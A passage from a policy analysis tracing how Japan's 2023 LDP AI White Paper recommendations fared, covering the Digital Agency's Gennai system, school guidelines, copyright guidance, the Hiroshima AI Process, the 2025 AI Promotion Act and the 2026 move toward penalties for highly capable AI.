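Confidentiality is the other obstacle. A draft answer may reveal a policy the government hasn't announced, or a weak point the minister would rather avoid. Ministries sort information into three confidentiality levels. Level 1 needs no special protection, level 2 covers material whose leak could harm people's rights or the work of government, and level 3 is for material close to an official secret. The 2023 rule barred officials from entering level 2 or 3 information into public chatbots, so they couldn't use them for many real drafts.

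By September 2026 the Digital Agency had solved much of the confidentiality problem. Its own system accepts information up to level 2, subject to each ministry's rules. The data stays in Japan, and the agency's contracts stop suppliers from training models on what officials type. Officials could use an app to search and analyse past parliamentary answers. The app for drafting new answers was apparently unfinished. The agency's slides described it as "in development", though they also listed it among the apps already provided. The white paper had called for visible results from its pilots in a short time 41 months earlier.

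### The 2025 guideline and Gennai

The white paper also called for a guideline to speed up the use of AI across government. The ministries' 2023 agreement met this request only in part, because it was about what staff should not do. A fuller guideline followed in May 2025. The Digital Agency wrote it with help from the economy and communications ministries, and it covers buying and using generative AI, as the communications ministry's 2026 white paper explains. Each ministry has to appoint a chief AI officer and assess whether a planned use is high-risk, for example because the public will see a model's output before an official has checked it. A board of outside advisers helps with difficult cases.

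Ministries also report regularly on their systems. By the end of December 2025, all 25 were using generative AI and 18 had made it available throughout the organisation, according to the Digital Agency's summary for its advisory board. The ministries reported no harmful incidents, but they can report only the problems they notice, and an invented fact in an internal memo is easy to miss.

The same month as the guideline, the Digital Agency gave its own staff a system called Gennai, a pun on "gen AI" and the name of Hiraga Gennai, an eighteenth-century inventor. Staff open it in a browser and choose a general chatbot or an app for a particular job, such as translation, transcription or legal research. According to the agency's August 2025 usage report, 717 employees, around 60% of a staff of about 1,200, used the most popular app between May and July, and 378 used the next. Demand was highest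 for chat and for help with writing. The user counts include anyone who ran an app even once, and the agency's staff are probably keener on new software than most officials.

Other ministries joined on a much larger scale. In December 2025 Takaichi said that more than 100,000 officials should be able to use Gennai from the following May. The agency opened it to about 180,000, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use Gennai or whether it saves them time.

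Gennai now has more than 40 apps, which cover a good part of the project team's list. One transcribes recordings, which helps with minutes. Another, Lawsy, answers questions about the law and gives its sources. A third sorts public comments on draft rules, which can number in the tens of thousands. However, none of the apps the agency names answers questions from the public. They help officials with their own questions, such as those about travel expenses.

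The agency planned to add AI agents in about October 2026. An agent carries out a long series of steps by itself, such as opening files, searching the web and writing a report. Officials were to write down how they do a task as a "skill" that an agent could follow, and share it with other ministries. This could keep knowledge in an office when people change jobs, which Japanese officials do every two or three years. Sharing skills could also spread one official's mistake across the government, so the agency wants people to stay involved in any process that uses AI.

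Gennai's team trains officials, answers their questions and promotes its use, which makes it close to the support team that the project team had asked for. Gennai's team has also released part of the code so that local governments can build their own versions. From April 2027, ministries will have to pay for Gennai out of their own budgets. Their decisions about whether to pay for it will be better evidence of its value than the number of people with access.

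The white paper's influence is easier to trace here than in most other areas. Taira, who had chaired the project team and led the writing of the recommendations, was the minister in charge of the Digital Agency when it carried them out by publishing the guideline and launching Gennai. Another minister might well have done the same, because officials had been running trials since 2023.

### Cities that use AI in one or two fields

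Japan's government relaxes particular regulations in its national strategic special zones. One kind of zone, the "Super City", is for cities that want to use advanced technology throughout daily life. A city has to offer advanced services in at least about five fields, such as transport, medical care and energy, and list in advance the regulations it wants changed. By 2023, only Tsukuba and Osaka had won the status, both in 2022.

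The project team thought that these conditions did not suit AI well. A small town might have one good idea, for buses or elderly care, and no use for the other four fields. It also could not know at the start which rules would get in the way, because the technology kept changing. The team wanted zones to be open to cities with plans for only one or two fields.

The white paper's formal request was weaker. It asked the government to strongly support local projects, and to review the system and improve it if necessary. Officials could meet the second request by reviewing the system and concluding that it needed no changes. In 2024 the government created a new kind of zone, in which distant local governments work together on a shared problem. It chose Fukushima and Nagasaki for drones, and Miyagi and Kumamoto for the chip industry. These zones have the narrow focus that the team wanted, but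 they are not AI zones, and the government did not change the Super City rule.

### Companies

Two of the five requests about companies were for an urgent survey of how foundation models would affect each industry and a guideline on managing AI. The guideline became part of the wider work on AI rules. A third asked the government to recommend that larger companies appoint a chief digital officer, a senior manager responsible for AI and data. This recommendation would be easy to make, and companies could ignore it. The government set a stricter rule for itself in the 2025 guideline, which requires every ministry to have a chief AI officer.

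The project team's other two requests were harder: more AI start-ups, and a move to the cloud for small companies' IT systems. The team saw the move as a precondition for benefiting from AI. A company that keeps its orders on paper, or on one old computer, has little data that an AI system can use. The Council was more hopeful, and thought that companies that had never used digital technology well might use AI to transform themselves in one go.

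The economy ministry was already subsidising software for small companies, including cloud fees, under a programme that began in 2017, and it added AI to the programme's name for 2026. Small companies remain behind larger ones. According to the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, about half of all companies had a policy of using generative AI, but only about a third of small and medium-sized ones did.

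The last request was for help with retraining and with how companies employ and pay AI specialists. Kishida had promised ¥1 trillion over five years for retraining in October 2022, before the project team existed. The Council treated retraining mainly as a response to job losses, but also asked for an early review of the national standards for digital skills. The economy ministry quickly revised them in August 2023 to cover generative AI. The standards only describe what workers should know, and employers still have to give them time to learn it.

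### Schools

The AI White Paper called for an urgent rule on whether pupils could use large language models, and for AI literacy to have a definite place in the curriculum. It noted benefits in new ways of learning, but warned that pupils who could produce an essay instantly might lose the will to write one. Some primary schools abroad had already banned the models, while Japan had no policy.

The Council reported in May 2023 that the education ministry was aiming to issue a guideline before the summer, and the ministry published a provisional one on 4 July. The guideline neither banned nor required generative AI. It advised schools to teach pupils how the technology works and where it goes wrong before letting them use it freely. A class might look for errors in a chatbot's answer, for example. It also advised schools to be especially careful with younger children, and it treated handing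 in a chatbot's work as one's own as cheating. The ministry also chose about 50 schools to try out the technology.

In December 2024 the ministry replaced this with a second version and dropped the word "provisional". The new guideline has separate advice for teachers, pupils and education boards, and it covers teachers' own work, such as preparing lessons and writing letters to parents, more fully. It still leaves most decisions to schools, so a pupil's access to AI depends a good deal on the school and the teacher.

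The curriculum changes more slowly because the ministry rewrites it only about once a decade. In September 2025 its advisers proposed adding lessons on information in primary schools and a new subject covering information and technology in lower secondary schools. The ministry expects primary schools to start using the new curriculum in 2030. Children who started primary school in the month the white paper appeared will finish in March 2029, before the new lessons begin.

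## Risks, regulation and international rules

Five of the white paper's recommendations are about rules. The project team wanted the government to study where AI might need binding law and to help write international rules. It also wanted officials to remove old rules that held AI back, grant exemptions faster, and consider guidelines on how intellectual property law applies to generative AI.

### The case for moving closer to Europe and America

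The LDP team wrote in its draft that Japan had relied on guidelines since 2019 and had left AI in fields such as medicine and transport to the laws of those fields. But people would increasingly use AI products across borders, and the leading foundation models came mainly from Western companies. Military uses and other security risks were growing too. The European Union and the United States had begun to design compatible laws that reflected the same values. The team concluded that if Japan chose an entirely different framework, the risks would eventually outweigh the benefits, and Japan's AI market could become isolated.

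The Japanese draft uses the word *izure* ("eventually"), but the party's English summary uses "in the near future", which is much more urgent.

Even if every step of the argument is true, it has a gap, because a Japanese company that sells an AI product in Europe has to obey European law whatever the law is at home. Having no Japanese law would not make this harder, though a law that contradicted Europe's would. The case for legislating therefore rests on other benefits, such as persuading foreign regulators to accept Japanese safety checks.

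Western opinion was also less united than the team thought. Two months later, the AI Strategy Council's Tentative Summary described opinion abroad as divided, with people in both Europe and America arguing for relying on existing law wherever it was enough. An annex cited Italy, where the deputy prime minister had called the data protection authority's suspension of ChatGPT excessive.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027. The US federal government moved away from regulation. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that December he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. By then California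 had passed a law for developers of the most powerful models. A Japanese government that wanted to follow "the West" in late 2026 could therefore find much more to copy in EU and Californian law than in US federal policy.

### Three areas of risk

The team grouped the risks that foreign lawmakers were discussing into three areas:

- **Human rights and safety.** Criminals could use AI, companies could exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and governments could watch their citizens as authoritarian states do.
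- **National security.** The examples included military AI, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology abroad, and foreign AI products that secretly gather intelligence.
- **Interference in democracy.** Foreign powers could meddle in elections, spread falsehoods about history, fake videos of politicians, or flood a bill with AI-written comments.

The recommendation was cautious. The team asked the government to analyse foreign rules and examine the areas where measures, "including legal regulation", seemed necessary, which it could do without passing any law.

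In nearly every example, a person, a company or a state uses AI to do harm. None involves a model that does something its makers did not intend and cannot stop. The team also did not propose testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. Both ideas were available to the team at the time. Kojin Oshiba, whose company tested AI systems for weaknesses, had spoken to the team about AI risk on 3 March. On 22 March, eight days before the date on the draft, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

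According to CSIS's history of Japanese AI policy, the Japanese public is less anxious than Western publics about future AI that could threaten humanity, so there was almost no debate about strict rules to prevent it. This cultural explanation may be right, but few Western governments had a policy on such AI in March 2023 either.

### The Council's seven risks

The Council listed risks closer to daily life: leaks of confidential or personal information, easier and more sophisticated crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, the use of AI in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. The project team's list also included crime, privacy, disinformation and cyberattacks, but not unemployment, although the white paper discussed AI's effects on workers elsewhere.

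For most of these risks, the Council started from existing law. Using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner into sending money, for example, is already fraud under the penal code. If existing law, guidelines and enforcement fell short, the Council said, the government should look at how other countries handled the problem and consider new measures. The members warned against treating hard law and soft law as an either-or choice. They also hoped technology would help, as spam filters had with junk email, and suggested software to detect AI-made images.

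This approach works best when the harm is familiar and the police can find whoever is responsible, and less well when the harm is new or so large that punishing someone afterwards does little good. The Council left those cases to further study. It mentioned the open letter only in its annex on foreign debate.

### Old rules and faster exemptions

Many Japanese regulations require a paper document, a visual inspection, a qualified person permanently on site, or attendance in person. The Digital Agency calls these "analogue regulations". An inspector may have to examine a structure in person even when a drone and an image-recognition model could find the same cracks. The project team hoped each repealed rule would create demand for AI, leading to better AI that would make it possible to repeal more rules. It asked the government to share the results of technical trials with ministries and companies,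 so that one successful trial could help change rules elsewhere.

The team acknowledged that the agency was already preparing a bill to change many such rules at once. Parliament passed it in June 2023, but little of the credit belongs to the white paper.

The team also wanted to improve two existing procedures. Under the "grey zone" system, a company asks the government whether its planned business would break a particular rule. In a regulatory "sandbox", the company tests the business under limited conditions before the government decides whether to change the rule. The team complained that AI companies often ran into established interests and political friction, which faster procedures would only partly address.

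This work was far from finished in 2026. In June, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council argued that rules should specify the result a company must achieve rather than the method (Takafumi Ochiai, Makiko Nakamuro, Michiko Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*). They also wanted better regulatory sandboxes, and new or stricter rules where the risks required them. The council aims to finish its proposals around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The government plans to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules for obstacles to AI, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*.

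### Copyright

Japanese copyright law was already generous to AI developers. Since 2019, an exception has let anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis without permission or payment. It does not apply if the purpose is to enjoy the work's creative expression, or if the copying unreasonably harms the owner's interests. The project team hoped guidelines would help AI progress while preventing abuse. The Council wanted officials to explain the current law carefully before considering anything else.

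In August 2023, bodies representing newspapers, magazines, book publishers and photographers objected that the copyright exception gave rights holders too little protection. They objected to the law itself, so explaining it more clearly could not satisfy them. A model trained on an illustrator's pictures might produce cheap substitutes for her work without copying any one of them.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs published its guidance in March 2024, after receiving about 25,000 public comments. It kept the exception for AI training but described its limits. For example, a developer who trains a model in order to reproduce particular works can't rely on it. When a user generates an image, the ordinary test for infringement applies: whether the image resembles a protected work and derives from it. If the work was in the training data, the agency would normally presume that the image derives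 from it, even if the user had never seen the original. But copyright does not protect a style, so an illustrator usually has no claim against a picture that only looks like her work.

The guidance does not bind the courts. It met the project team's request and gave creators some useful arguments, but it did not give them a right to refuse training or a right to payment. Creators kept seeking stronger protection. When the government consulted the public on its plans for AI law in the winter of 2024–25, the Council's secretariat received 4,557 comments, including some from the newspaper association, the recording industry, a music copyright society and an anime and film association. The AI Promotion Act that followed did not change the copyright exception.

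### The Hiroshima AI Process

The project team asked that Japan use forums such as that year's G7 summit to take an active and strategic part in writing international rules. The G7 leaders agreed at Hiroshima in May 2023 to start the talks that became the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they published eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct that explains how to follow them.

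The code covers much of what the white paper left out. Under the code, developers should test their models inside and outside the company before release and watch for misuse afterwards. The dangers it lists include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. It also covers security, labels for AI-made content, and protection of personal data and intellectual property.

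Nobody can punish a company for ignoring the code. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report voluntarily on how they apply it, through a system run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These reports let customers and critics compare a company's promises with its conduct. Japan also gathered support beyond the G7. By May 2024, a "Friends Group" had 49 countries and regions, according to Japan Up Close (2024).

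Little of this came from the white paper. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 by rotation, and any host would have put ChatGPT on the agenda. Japan had also been interested in the subject for years. When it last held the presidency, in 2016, its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed principles for AI research to the other G7 ministers. European and American officials were already discussing a voluntary code in the spring of 2023. The white paper may have helped show Kishida that his party would support him, but its request was too general to have shaped the 2023 principles.

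### Guidelines for business and a safety institute

At home, the Council asked the communications and economy ministries in June 2023 to merge their existing AI guidelines and update them for generative AI. In April 2024, the ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which advise companies that develop, provide or use AI. The guidelines follow the Hiroshima code and provide the guidance on how companies should manage AI that the white paper requested.

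CSIS considers such guidelines workable in Japan because most businesses there accept them as part of normal relations with the government. But it adds that the guidelines often don't reach small companies and that people with bad intentions ignore them. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* similarly supports non-binding rules, citing cooperation between government and industry and companies' accountability to society. Both arguments are weaker for an American developer with little at stake in Japan.

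Japan announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2023 and launched it in February 2024 to evaluate the safety of AI models. The institute did not come from the white paper's recommendations. Its announcement came a month after the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, around which Britain and the United States set up similar institutes. Japan's institute has been small, but the Prime Minister has indicated that she wants it to grow towards the size of Britain's, around 200 staff, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

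### A strict draft and a light law

In February 2024, volunteers from the project team's working group went much further than the white paper by drafting a law for the most advanced models. Under *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Keiji Tonomura, Jun Okada, Naoto Ikegai and colleagues, 2024), the government would designate which developers the law covered. Those developers would have to arrange tests for dangerous weaknesses, share information about risks and report to the government, and they would face penalties if they disobeyed. Okada helped write the draft while sitting on the Council, which had recommended trying existing law first.

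The drafters compared Europe, the United States and China, and concluded that all three were moving towards binding rules for such models. Their draft put the white paper's argument for aligning with other countries' rules into legal clauses. CSIS thinks the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, rather than to reduce the risks in Japan.

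For a few months the government seemed to agree. In May 2024 a paper from the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team also recommended rules for large foundation models. Then a study group under the Council met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others, as AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 records. In February 2025 the group proposed a much lighter law and rejected regulating models by their size.

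CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, by Hiroki Habuka, gives several reasons for the change. Nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well. Trump had repealed the American order and Europe was having doubts about its own law, so the argument for following the West now favored doing less. The LDP had also lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made an ambitious bill hard to pass.

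Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. The Act provides for the AI Strategy Headquarters, the AI Basic Plan and guidelines in line with international norms. The government is to collect information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate, but the Act has no fines or other penalties. The government may publish the name of a company that breaks the rules, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

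Habuka argues that AI mostly worsens existing dangers rather than creating new ones, so laws on medicine, finance or fraud can deal with them. He also argues that a law that fixes technical requirements may be out of date within a year. But he foresees that if cooperation is voluntary, companies that share information could be criticized for what they disclose, while those that refuse escape attention.

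Expertise was another weak point. Japanese officials usually stay in government for life, and CSIS found few outside two ministries who knew much about AI. The Act also did not bring Japan closer to other countries' rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the Act's approach to enforcement as significantly different from foreign frameworks, a difference the project team had warned against in 2023.

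An early test of the Act came within weeks, in October 2025, when people were using OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to make clips of famous anime characters and the government asked the company not to infringe copyright. Taira, then the digital minister, hoped that OpenAI would comply voluntarily, but raised the possibility of using the Act. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control, so the episode is poor evidence that the Act worked.

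### The review of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the government had changed course again. In May the LDP proposed stronger oversight, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*. In June ministers published a draft of the second AI Basic Plan that highlighted AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. On 10 July Takaichi announced a review of the AI Promotion Act and a stronger AI Safety Institute, so that the government itself could evaluate high-performance AI, according to her remarks on the Prime Minister's Office website.

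A Cabinet Office working group began the review on 28 October and had a first draft two weeks later. The draft included a duty to keep AI safe and orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The same news site covered the fuller outline of 18 November.

Under that outline, companies providing highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and then order them. Companies would be penalized for refusing to report or to obey, but not for neglecting safety measures alone, so they wouldn't have to guess what a court would consider safe enough. But the government would have to know enough to ask the right questions, which is probably why the outline also gives the AI Safety Institute a bigger role.

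The working group still opposes a general law on all AI risks. It wants binding rules only where existing law falls short: the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as chemical or biological agents, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. The project team's 2023 list of risks included cyberattacks but not unexpected behaviour.

The strongest evidence for the change came from officials' experience with the Act. When they investigated under its information-gathering powers, some companies refused to cooperate, and officials could not compel them. The working group also pointed to the duties companies already had in the EU and California, which revived the argument for aligning Japan's rules with those abroad.

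It is not yet decided which models the rules will cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, while California and other US states with such laws set the threshold at 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute falls between the two thresholds. LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model used less than a quarter of the EU threshold. Under either threshold, the law would apply mostly to foreign companies, at least at first. The working group insists that the law must cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan.

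Companies disagreed about how much regulation they could accept. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient. It supported mandatory reports of serious incidents, and wanted a single evaluation and report to count in every country. Google asked that companies have no duties before a product's release, and that they report incidents only when serious harm had actually occurred in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model-building subsidiary, wanted protection for trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to apply equally to foreign services, since it would otherwise bear costs that its competitors could avoid.

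On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Akihisa Shiozaki, once the project team's executive director and now a state minister at the Cabinet Office, spoke at the working group's meeting that day. The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament.
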